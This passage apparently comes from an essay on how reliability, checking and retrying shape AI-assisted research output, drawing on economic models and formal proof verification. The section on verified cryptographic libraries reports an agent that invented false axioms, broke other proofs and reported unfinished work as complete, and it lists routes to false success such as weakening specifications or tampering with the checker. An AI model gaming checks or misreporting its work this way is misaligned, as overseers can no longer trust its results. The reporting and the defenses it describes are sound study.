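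Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A programmer with no medical training might be of little help in deciding what a hospital's readmission data mean.

### Too little work and wrong work

The inputs in these CES models are quantities. When interpretation is the weak link, the laboratory has too little of it, and hiring more interpreters helps. Kremer's q instead describes whether the work is done correctly, and adding people doesn't improve that if they all analyse the same leaked data.

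A laboratory can have both problems at once. Its output of sound research is then

sound results = projects finished × Q

The scarcest input limits the number of projects finished. The number of sound results is that figure multiplied by Q, the end-to-end success rate, which silent errors lower. For example, agents at a laboratory might code 1,000 projects a year while its researchers have time to interpret only 50. If each project has twenty steps and each step has a reliability of 0.95, about 18 of the 50 results are sound. Doubling the coding capacity adds no sound results, because the laboratory already has far more code than it can use. Doubling the number of researchers raises the number of sound results to about 36, and raising per-step reliability to 0.98 with the same staff raises it to about 33.

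The same equation shows when free work leaves research worse off. In the coding example, with σ at 0.3 and the programmers gone, output rises by 24%. But if the programmers' code was right 99% of the time, the free code is right only 80% of the time, and nobody notices the errors, then the amount of sound research stays about the same and a larger share of the published results is false.

Scarcity is also easier to notice than a silent error. In Jones's account, weak links are the source of scarcity and therefore earn high returns, so people have a reason to move to them. A silent error creates no queue and raises nobody's pay. Visible failures are closer to scarcity. If a machine produces usable parts 80% of the time and the rest are thrown away, it works at 80% of its nominal speed.

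Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harms. Faster growth requires automating nearly all the links, but damaging a single one can do great harm. His examples are someone using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### O-ring jobs and foolproof jobs

Not every mistake in research spoils the whole project, so Kremer's multiplicative model fits some tasks better than others. *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, by Garett Jones of George Mason University (not the Charles Jones above), divides jobs along these lines. O-ring jobs, such as making microchips, have several steps, and a mistake in any one of them can destroy the product's value. In *foolproof* jobs, such as gardening or house cleaning, two mediocre workers provide as much useful labour as one excellent worker.

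He gives the O-ring sector Kremer's production function. In the foolproof sector, he adds up all the workers' skills to get the total effective labour. A worker of skill 0.9 is worth 90% as much as a perfect one in a foolproof job, but two such workers in a two-step O-ring job produce only 81% (0.9²) as much as two perfect ones. The less skilled workers therefore take the foolproof jobs.

Garett Jones wanted to explain why differences in skill have only a modest effect on wages within a country but go with very large differences in output between countries. His model has an O-ring sector and a foolproof sector. Highly skilled people can work in either, so they must earn the same in both, and less skilled workers in the foolproof sector earn only slightly less than they do. However, a country whose best workers are slightly less skilled than another country's loses a great deal of output in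 its O-ring sector.

A test made up of unrelated questions scores AI agents as if a mistake on one task never ruined the work on others, which can hide large differences in how well they would do on long projects.

Research tasks fall into these two groups according to whether a mistake affects only one item or everything that comes later. If an agent in the hospital project mislabeled 1% of the 8,000 training records at random, the random forest would still have 7,920 correctly labeled examples and would probably lose little accuracy. But if the agent used the wrong definition of a readmission, it would apply that definition to all 8,000 records.

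| Task | Type | Effect of a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting papers that might be relevant | Foolproof | The review lacks one paper |
| Labelling individual training records | Mostly foolproof | Scattered errors add noise |
| Suggesting ideas for others to choose from | Foolproof | Someone wastes time rejecting a bad idea |
| Defining the outcome | O-ring | Every label measures the wrong thing |
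| Splitting the data | O-ring | The test scores become meaningless |
| Writing the metric script | O-ring | Every reported score is wrong |
| Interpreting the results | O-ring | The conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence |

A single stage of a project can contain both foolproof tasks and tasks in which one error ruins the result. In a literature search, missing one paper usually does little harm, but taking the wrong definition from the paper that everyone relies on can void the study. A laboratory could safely give the foolproof tasks to a cheap, less reliable model if it assigned work by task rather than by stage.

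### How long the weak links last

A weak link limits output only until someone strengthens it or a machine takes it over, so Jones and Tonetti also studied how quickly that happens, starting with US history. In their model, people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once those are cheaper. To date these switches, they used an OpenAI research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate which ones machines were doing in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and about 80% in 2023.

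Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Automation helped mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which were improving faster. If machines had improved as fast as they did but firms had given them no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth since then would have been at least 87% lower.

They then simulated a future in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and a fixed share of the extra output pays for research that produces more ideas. Research draws on the same automated tasks as the rest of the economy, so automation speeds up the production of ideas as well as goods.

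The two main scenarios differ in how much faster machines improve than people. In the first, the gap stays at 3.6% a year, as it has been since 1950, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. In the second, machines everywhere improve 9.5% a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These figures come from a draft dated March 2026. Charles Jones presented revised figures in his May talk, with a 15% gain by 2060 in the slower scenario and growth of 13% a year by 2040 in the faster one.

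The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when learning in one task began to carry over to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, which he considers too early to show the effect. He also predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030. He attributes the model's slow growth almost entirely to its low elasticity, which he expects to stop mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour.

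Jones and Tonetti's own formula suggests that the pace of automation matters more than he allows. They summarise the strength of the feedback in a single number, Φ, and growth eventually explodes if it is above 1, even with a constant population:

Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity + x/(1−σ)) / growth in output

Here x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With people improving by 0.5% a year, output growing by 3%, x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, Φ is about 1. Raising σ to 0.5 increases Φ to 1.3, while raising x to 4%, the computer industry's rate, increases Φ to about 2. Bayesian Investor accepts that the model would probably produce his forecast under his own assumptions. He and the two economists therefore disagree mainly about how soon machines will be able to do the remaining tasks.

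The historical data cannot settle this, and they are also shaky. If the true rate of automation was half what the AI tool reported, the estimated lower bound on the machines' advantage in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. Bayesian Investor's forecast depends heavily on progress in robotics, but his main evidence for that progress is that AI has improved quickly at cognitive tasks. The gap between cognitive tasks and robotics matters less for a machine-learning project, where almost all the work happens on a computer.

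In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task in fixed proportions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions this structure, arguing that companies have strong incentives to aim their research at the bottlenecks. Charles Jones's earlier model supports this argument, since moving resources to the weak links there kept complementarity from reducing output further. A laboratory that had automated its coding would presumably put much of its effort into automating interpretation next.

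Coey also objects that the model treats all ideas as a single stock, so it cannot represent AI that specifically improves AI. It also does not allow for AI making research itself more efficient, for example by helping scientists recombine earlier findings. Jones and Tonetti could represent some of this as faster automation, as they do in the computer-industry scenario, but they would need a different model to predict it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites one by Davidson and colleagues, in which innovations in one field help others. It reports that growth can explode in that model despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

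Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI. This would change the model less than it might seem, because machines in the existing model can already fully replace people at any task the machines can do. The important question would still be which tasks the digital workers could do.

His objection about how people and machines share a task is harder to answer. In the model, a better machine never makes a person more productive at a task that the person still does. But a researcher interpreting a result might have an AI system list rival explanations and check each against the data, which would strengthen the weak link without taking it over. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their own tasks by 0.5% a year. They chose this figure by introspection to fit the slow improvement in their historical data, most of which predates such assistants.

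## How checking and retrying decide whether reliability multiplies output

The student could lose an afternoon or her whole conclusion to the duplicate hospital records, depending on how much later work relies on them when someone notices. A laboratory can control how much work is exposed to such an error by choosing where to put its *checkpoints*, the places where a person or program tests the work before it continues.

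### Ten steps under three checking regimes

Suppose a project has ten steps that each take one unit of work, and an agent gets each step right with probability 0.9. For simplicity, assume that errors are independent, that checks take no work and are never wrong, and that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first try.

If a check follows every step, the agent repeats any step that fails until it passes. A step with reliability q takes 1/q tries on average, so the expected cost of the project is

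1/q₁ + 1/q₂ + … + 1/q₁₀ = 10/0.9 ≈ 11.1

If the only check comes at the end, and a failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the project needs 1/Q full attempts on average, which cost

10/q¹⁰ = 10/0.9¹⁰ ≈ 28.7

Without checking, each result takes 10 units, but 65% of the results are wrong. The table also shows the same figures for an agent with a reliability of 0.95.

| When the checks happen | Cost per result, q = 0.90 | Cost per result, q = 0.95 | Gain in sound results per unit of work |
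| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After every step | 11.1 | 10.5 | 6% |
| Once, at the end | 28.7 | 16.7 | 72% |
| Never | 10 (65% are wrong) | 10 (40% are wrong) | 72% |

The better agent produces 6% more sound results if someone checks every step, about the same gain as on a list of unrelated jobs. It produces 72% more if no one checks or if someone checks only at the end. The gain is the same in both of these cases because a final check doesn't create sound results. At q = 0.90, a thousand units of work yield about 35 sound results and 65 false ones, and a final check only removes the false ones. Checking every step raises the number of sound results to 90.

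With a check after every step, the total work is a sum over the steps, so the steps don't interact the way workers do in Kremer's model. Raising one step's reliability from 0.90 to 0.95 saves 0.06 units of work, regardless of how reliable the other steps are. With a single check at the end, the same improvement saves 1.5 units, and it would save more if the other steps were less reliable. An unreliable step also adds less work when every step is checked. If the agent's reliability at interpretation is only 0.5, the total rises from 11.1 to 12 units with a check after every step, but from 28.7 to 52 with a single check at the end.

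Frequent checks let the agent stop soon after a mistake and keep the steps it has already finished. Sobel's bill counters get only the first benefit, since they notice at once when they lose count but have to start the stack again. Under that rule, ten steps take (1 − q¹⁰)/((1 − q) · q¹⁰) units, or 18.7 at q = 0.90. Stopping early therefore accounts for 10 of the 17.6 units that separate the two checked regimes, and keeping finished work accounts for the other 7.6.

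### How far apart to put the checks

Most projects fall somewhere between a check after every step and a single check at the end. If an n-step project has a checkpoint every m steps, and a failure sends the agent back only to the previous checkpoint, the expected cost is

n/q^m

The exponent is the number of steps between checkpoints, and the project's length no longer affects it. A hundred-step project with a check every five steps therefore has an elasticity of 5 with respect to reliability, half that of a ten-step project with one check at the end.

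Checks also take work. If each check takes c units, the expected total work becomes n · (1 + c/m)/q^m. The table gives this total for a ten-step project when a check takes half as much work as a step.

| Steps between checks | q = 0.90 | q = 0.95 | q = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.7 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 18.6 | 14.2 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 30.1 | 17.5 | 11.6 |

The best spacing between checks, m, satisfies m · (m + c) = c/(−ln q). When checks are quick and errors are rare, this is close to m = √(c/(1 − q)), so an agent that makes a quarter as many errors can complete about twice as many steps between checks. The gap should also be longer when checks take more time, as when a researcher has to read the work. But a program that looks for records common to the training and test sets runs in seconds, so the student has no reason to wait until the end of the project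 to use it.

### When an unchecked result is worth having

Suppose nobody checks the result at all. A sound result is worth v to the people who use it, and a false one costs them h. The expected value of publishing is

Q · v − (1 − Q) · h

This is positive only if Q is greater than h/(v + h). If a false result does as much harm as a sound one does good, Q must exceed one half. In a twenty-step project, each step then needs a reliability of at least 0.5^(1/20), or about 0.966. If a false result does four times as much harm, the required reliability is 0.989. If it does a quarter as much harm, 0.923 is enough. The cost of doing the research raises all these thresholds.

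Near the break-even point, reliability can matter far more than Kremer's exponent suggests. With v = h, a ten-step project loses 0.30v on average when q is 0.90 but gains 0.20v when q is 0.95. In a twenty-step project, raising q from 0.97 to 0.98 produces only 23% more sound results but nearly quadruples the net value, because the harm from false results also falls.

The harm from the student's false finding depends partly on what readers do with it. Patients may suffer if a hospital replaces its software because of the finding, but if the hospital's analysts test it on their own records first, the only harm is the effort spent on the test.

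The same formula gives the value of a check. With a perfect check at the end, the laboratory publishes only sound results and earns Q · v per project. Without one, it can either publish everything or do nothing. The check is therefore worth the smaller of Q · v and (1 − Q) · h, which is largest at the break-even point. Checking adds little when agents produce very few sound results to publish, or when they make very few errors to remove.

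### Checkers that make mistakes

Real checkers miss some errors and reject some good work. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a study of how to divide computing between producing answers and checking them, describes a checker by two probabilities. One is the chance that it accepts correct work, here t, and the other is the chance that it accepts wrong work, here f. By Bayes' rule, acceptance multiplies the odds that a piece of work is correct by t/f:

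odds after acceptance = q/(1 − q) · t/f

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct steps and 20% of wrong ones. An agent with a reliability of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1 of getting a step right, and the check raises the odds for accepted steps to about 43 to 1, or a reliability of 0.977. If this checker examines every step, 79% of ten-step projects are sound, and each project takes 11.4 units of work. Raising the agent's own reliability to 0.95 increases the sound share to 90% and reduces the work to 11.0 units, so sound results per unit of work rise by 18%. This gain is smaller than the 72% with no checks but larger than the 6% with perfect checks, because the errors that the checker misses still compound along the chain.

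Missed errors are worse than false alarms when the agent can try again. If a checker rejects half the good work but never accepts wrong work, the agent has to repeat many steps, but the accepted results are all sound. Errors that the checker misses stay in the results undetected, however often the agent retries.

An imperfect check at the end can still make a project worth publishing. The break-even condition becomes Q/(1 − Q) · t/f > h/v. With the checker above and v = h, the reliability required of each step in a twenty-step project falls from 0.966 to 0.916.

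How trustworthy an accepted result is depends on the project's difficulty as well as the checker's quality. Suppose a checker accepts all correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If an agent solves a problem half the time, about 5% of its accepted answers are wrong. If it solves the problem once in a hundred tries, 83% are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this effect for mathematical reasoning and tests it by having human experts mark answers that an automatic checker had accepted. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose with the number of attempts a problem had needed. Language models asked to mark the answers underestimated how often the checker was wrong.

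### How many approvals to require

One remedy for a fallible checker is to add another. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this choice in organisations that accept or reject projects. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) compares a hierarchy, where two managers must both approve a project, with a polyarchy, where either can approve it alone. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects and also fewer good ones.

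With two independent reviewers who each accept 95% of sound results and 20% of false ones, a hierarchy accepts 90% of the sound results (0.95²) and 4% of the false ones. A polyarchy accepts 99.75% and 36%. The table gives the net value of the results each arrangement accepts from a hundred projects, counting +1 for a sound result and −1 for a false one.

| Who has to approve | 35 of 100 projects are sound | 90 of 100 projects are sound |
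| --- | --- | --- |
| A single reviewer | 20 | 84 |
| Both of two reviewers | 29 | 81 |
| Either of two reviewers | 12 | 86 |

Requiring a second approval is worthwhile when most of the work is wrong, but not when most of it is right. A laboratory that required two approvals because its agents were unreliable should therefore reconsider that rule once they improve, unless false results do much more harm than sound ones do good.

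Sah's best rule for a larger committee is to accept a project once it has enough approvals to make its expected profit positive. This is the break-even condition again, with each vote changing the odds. Suppose five reviewers each judge correctly 80% of the time, and 35% of projects are sound. If a false result does as much harm as a sound one does good (v = h), three approvals are enough. If it does nine times as much harm, the committee should require four.

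Sah also suspected that long chains of approval stifle innovation, because reviewers are especially likely to reject good ideas that are unfamiliar. Two journals rejected Black and Scholes's paper on pricing financial options before one of them changed its mind. If every journal had held a veto, as in a strict hierarchy, nobody would have published it. A laboratory that filters its agents' hypotheses through several reviewers runs the same risk, although a rejection does less harm when an agent can test the idea with little effort.

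In principle, enough mediocre reviewers can produce a nearly perfect decision. Sah cites the Moore–Shannon theorem, which shows how to build a completely reliable system from unreliable components, but notes that it requires an infinite number of them. The number is still large when some risk of error is allowed. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), an agent makes M decisions about which changes to accept. If a judge wrongly accepts any bad change at most a third of the time, a majority of 18 · ln(M/δ) independent votes on each decision keeps the chance of even one false acceptance below δ. For 100 decisions and a 5% risk, the formula gives 137 votes per decision.

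The judge must meet the one-third limit on every bad change, which high average accuracy does not guarantee. A judge that is right 99% of the time but always overlooks leaked test data would approve the student's finding in all 137 votes.

### Several attempts at the same project

A laboratory can also run the whole project k times and keep the best attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one is sound is

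1 − (1 − Q)^k

For the ten-step agent with q = 0.90, five attempts raise the probability of at least one sound result from 35% to 88%, and ten raise it to 99%. The agent with q = 0.95 reaches 99% in five. With enough attempts, the weaker agent is almost as likely to produce a sound result, but the extra attempts cost more.

But someone has to recognise the sound result. Choosing at random gives a 35% chance of success, however many results there are. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found that, for many problems, correct answers appeared but were rare.

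Choosing well between an agent's attempts can help as much as using a better agent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trained a small model, Scout, to score an agent's attempts at a task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, picking the attempt Scout scored highest gave a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, a far larger model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, also much larger than Scout, chose from the same attempts, the success rate was 84.3%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests software repairs, Scout's advantage over Opus 4.6 was smaller, at 78.0% to 75.6%. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which gave agents one retry after a failure, also found that the remaining room for improvement lay in choosing between attempts, not in generating them.

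Attempts at the same project are rarely independent, because some projects are harder than others. Suppose the agent's success rate is 65% on half of its projects and 5% on the other half. Its average is still 35%, but the chance that at least one of five attempts is sound falls from 88% to 61%, because the extra attempts mostly help with projects it would have completed anyway.

The hard half of the projects also produces most of the false results. If the agent keeps trying until the checker described earlier (t = 0.95, f = 0.2) accepts something, 90% of the accepted results are sound on the easy projects but only 20% on the hard ones. Allowing more attempts doesn't change these percentages, but it makes a hard project more likely to end in an accepted result, which will usually be false.

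Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested retrying on short programming tasks. They let models try repeatedly until a program passed the tests supplied with the task, then ran that program through a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models had more false passes, meaning programs that passed the supplied tests but failed the hidden ones. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts. The share of false passes also rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks were solved early, leaving only the hard ones.

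Stroebl and his coauthors then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty. When the penalty was 4, none of the four models they examined benefited from more than five attempts, even if computing was free. At a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. The false-pass rate rose much more slowly for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

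Limiting the number of attempts limits the harm from wrongly accepted answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that these answers lower the success rate after N attempts by at most N · f, where f is the share of wrong answers the checker accepts. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, five attempts lose at most five percentage points. After hundreds of attempts, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and no longer limits the loss, and the success rate approaches its ceiling.

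### Errors that the maker and the checker share

So far the checker's mistakes have had nothing to do with the agent's. If both are language models trained on similar data, an error that one makes may look right to the other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the probability that two models both accept a false claim:

p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

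Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models are wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if the weaker model is wrong whenever the better one is.

The same formula can describe a checker that redoes each step of a ten-step project and accepts the agent's work if their answers match. Suppose the agent is wrong 10% of the time and the checker 5%, and that they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, 94% of finished projects are sound. The share falls to 76% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and to 58% if they overlap as much as possible. That is about the same as the 60% expected if the checker did the whole project alone, without any check.

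Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on sets of true and false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Choosing models from different families, a common precaution, helped only a little. When the researchers read the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% within families. A second way of reading the judgments gave a slight increase. Accuracy mattered more, so a laboratory should generally prefer a more accurate checker to one from a different family. These models judged fixed claims, and the overlap may be greater when one model checks what another has written.

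Large panels suffer from the same problem. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and that no number of similar models could exceed about 2.6. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on all three data sets. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, also got about 2.6 votes, from 21 combinations of models and prompts, although there the panel did beat every individual judge. At that rate, the 137 independent votes in the earlier example are out of reach.

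The overlap in errors may also grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both erred, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate or came from the same developer.

A different kind of evidence, such as running the code, can help where another opinion does not. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven model judges with a signal from an outside check. Accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points on questions where the panel had split four to three, and all of the improvement came from these close votes. But only 199 of the panel's 569 errors were on close votes. In the other 370, a clear majority of the judges was wrong, so one better vote could not change the outcome. A laboratory that sends only its disputed results for outside checks would miss these errors.

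Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. The two claims contradict each other, so two models that accept both share an error. This method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It cannot detect cases where both models consistently choose the false claim.

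### Seventeen million lines of proof

Mathematics has a nearly perfect checker. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that in a formal proof, a computer checks every inference down to the basic rules of logic. Such proofs used to take a lot of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

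On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and the AI-written proof is in Lean, a language for formal proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct a day later. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

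The proof has 17 million lines. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal error, the proof would have 17 such errors on average, and the chance of having none would be e^(−17), or about 1 in 24 million. Even a 98% chance of a sound proof would require an error rate of about one in a billion. But if a computer checks every line and the author repairs each one that fails, an error rate of one in a million means repairing only about 17 lines. Lines vary in importance and are not independent, but the difference is too large for this to matter. Checking each step therefore makes some projects possible that no realistic improvement in reliability could.

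People could not have replaced this check by reading the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the argument. Its second version, finished two days after the announcement, still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

Reliability then depends on the checker. Lean has a small central program, the kernel, that must accept every proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how researchers found a number of bugs in the kernel and similar programs during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner had not seen an agent do so without being asked.

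The usual defence is to run several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they do not share bugs. Unlike a panel of language models, these checkers can be deliberately written in different programming languages and with different methods. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. It accepted the Riemann proof, as did Lean's own kernel and several other checkers. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

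### Checking that the proof proves the right thing

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example. The code compiles and appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

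This slip would be discovered when nobody could prove the theorem. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it may be easier to prove than the real one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. According to the Xena post, 290 theorems had code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume so. Three of the papers without code have been retracted because of a sign error.

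For the Riemann hypothesis, this was a small problem. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Other theorems are harder to state. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills many journal articles. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

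An agent that can edit a theorem's statement or add axioms has easier ways to satisfy the checker than proving the theorem. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to prove that the code of a cryptographic library used by the messaging app Signal was correct. They told the agent not to invent axioms or break other parts of the proof, but enforced neither rule. The agent reported finishing 97.1% of the work. An audit found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms it had made up, 10 of them false for some inputs, and that 5 others had broken proofs elsewhere in the library.

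The surrounding software enforced only one rule, that the agent could not change the specification it was proving, and that rule held through all 451 rounds of work. The model's ability was not the main obstacle, since the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 properties in a fresh session for $45. Sun and colleagues therefore replaced their instructions with eight automatic checks, and accepted a round of work only if it passed all eight checks and the proof checker.

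| Route to false success | What the software checks |
| --- | --- |
| Declaring an unfinished proof complete | The number of open proofs has gone down |
| Inventing an axiom | The list of axioms has no new entries |
| Weakening the claim | The specification is identical to the original |
| Breaking another part of the library | Every edited file still passes |
| Tampering with the checker | The checking tools are unchanged |
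| Copying the answer | The agent has not read old versions of the code |
| Editing material outside the task | Protected files are unchanged |
| Using a command that skips the proof | The number of such commands has not risen |

With these checks and some additional tools, an agent completed the proofs in 11.4 hours for $467. The same model without them stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117 and reported the work as finished, but it still contained seven errors. The model had tested individual modules and stopped while the check of the whole library was still running.

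These safeguards cover only the routes to false success that Sun and colleagues thought of. People wrote the main specifications and the trusted axioms, so a mistake there would pass every check. The proofs show that the code computes the right values, but they don't show that it is secure against an attacker who measures its running time.

Most empirical research has no equivalent of a proof checker, but programs can come close for several of the eight checks. In the hospital project, a program could confirm that the test file has not changed since the start, that the metric script reads that file, that no patient record appears in both sets, and that every number in the write-up matches one in the logs. It could not determine whether the student's definition of a readmission was right.

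## Dividing the steps between people and agents

Judgments such as how to define a readmission take human time, which is scarce when agents do most of a project. Two economic models from 2026 apply Kremer's logic to dividing work between people and machines. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues ask which steps a firm should give to AI and where a person should check the work. Gans and Goldfarb ask what workers do with the time that machines free up.

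### Manual, augmented and automated steps

In Demirer and colleagues' model, a firm must complete every step in a sequence and wants to use as little human time as possible. It can handle each step in one of three ways.

- *Manual*: a person does the step without AI, which takes M hours.
- *Augmented*: AI does the step, and a person writes the request and checks the output. This takes A hours per attempt. The person repeats it until the output is right, so the average is A/q hours, where q is the AI's probability of success.
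- *Automated*: AI does the step and passes its output straight to another AI step, so no person spends any time on it.

A run of automated steps always ends in an augmented one, where a person checks the result of the whole run. Demirer and colleagues call this an AI chain. It is only a stretch of the project's full chain, so "block" is a clearer name here. All the steps in a block have to succeed in the same attempt, and the person checks only the last one. The expected human time is therefore

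A for the last step / (product of the q's in the block)

The model sets the AI's success rate on a step to q = α^d, where α is the quality of the AI (between 0 and 1) and d is the difficulty of the step. A step with d = 11 is as risky as eleven steps with d = 1. If α rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the success rate rises from 0.90 to 0.95 on a step with d = 1, and from 0.31 to 0.57 on one with d = 11. A new AI model that was better at coding but not at interpretation wouldn't fit this formula, since a higher α raises the success rate on every step.

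Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps. The time units are arbitrary, but hours make it easier to follow.

| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI's success rate | Cheapest on its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 25 hours | 25 hours | 0.95 | By hand, 25 hours |
| Second | 6 hours | 3.5 hours | 0.30 | By hand, 6 hours |
| Third | 8 hours | 4 hours | 0.90 | AI with a check, 4.4 hours |

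If the firm decides on each step separately, a person does the first two and the project takes 35.4 hours. If AI does all three as one block, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90, or about 0.26. AI needs about 3.9 attempts on average, and a person spends four hours checking each, for a total of 15.6 hours. Giving AI the whole block saves more than half the time, even though each of the first two steps, considered separately, takes less time when a person does it.

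Most of the saving comes from the first step. AI nearly always gets it right, and checking it takes as long as doing it, so the firm would like to skip the check. It can do so only if AI also does the second step, and this is the only reason to automate the second step. A block of just the second and third steps would take 14.8 hours, compared with 10.4 hours for treating them separately.

### Why it helps if the AI's good steps are adjacent

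The same steps can be worth automating in one order and not in another. Suppose AI has a success rate of 0.7 on two steps, which each take 8 hours by hand and 6 to check, and 0.3 on two others, which each take 6 hours by hand and 3.5 to check. If the two kinds alternate, the fastest plan is to do everything by hand, which takes 28 hours. If the two steps with the higher success rate are next to each other, AI can do both with a single check. They then take 6/0.7², or 12.2 hours, instead of 16, and the total falls to 24.2 hours.

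Demirer and colleagues measure this with a *fragmentation index*. Imagine a planner who knows in advance which steps the AI will get right on its first attempt. She puts each unbroken run of those steps under one check and handles every other step separately, in whichever way is cheaper. The index is the average cost of her plan. If every check takes one unit of time and no step takes less than that by hand, the order of the steps affects only one part of the index:

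− (q₁q₂ + q₂q₃ + … + qₙ₋₁qₙ)

Placing reliable steps next to each other raises this sum and lowers the index. With success rates of 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, the sum is 0.81. Putting the two reliable steps first raises it to 1.17, which saves about a third of a check.

The index is too rough to rank two similar projects. Demirer and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the best real plan costs between 0.8 and 4 times the index. Their proof also shows that a simple rule comes reasonably close to the best plan. The planner keeps adding steps to a block while the block's chance of success remains high, then checks it and starts another.

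The model assumes a fixed sequence of steps. In the hospital project, writing the code, setting up the baseline, running the experiments and computing the metric come one after another, so they seem well suited to a block. But a student who changes the code after looking at her first results departs from that sequence and puts a person back into the middle of the block.

### Why the gains speed up at certain thresholds

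As AI improves, the firm's best plan changes at particular values of α. Demirer and colleagues show this with the second and third steps from their earlier example, changing the difficulties to 11 and 1.

| AI quality, α | Cheapest plan | Human hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | Both steps by hand | 14.0 |
| 0.70 | Hard step by hand, AI does the easy one | 11.7 |
| 0.90 | Hard step by hand, AI does the easy one | 10.4 |
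| 0.95 | AI does both with one check | 7.4 |
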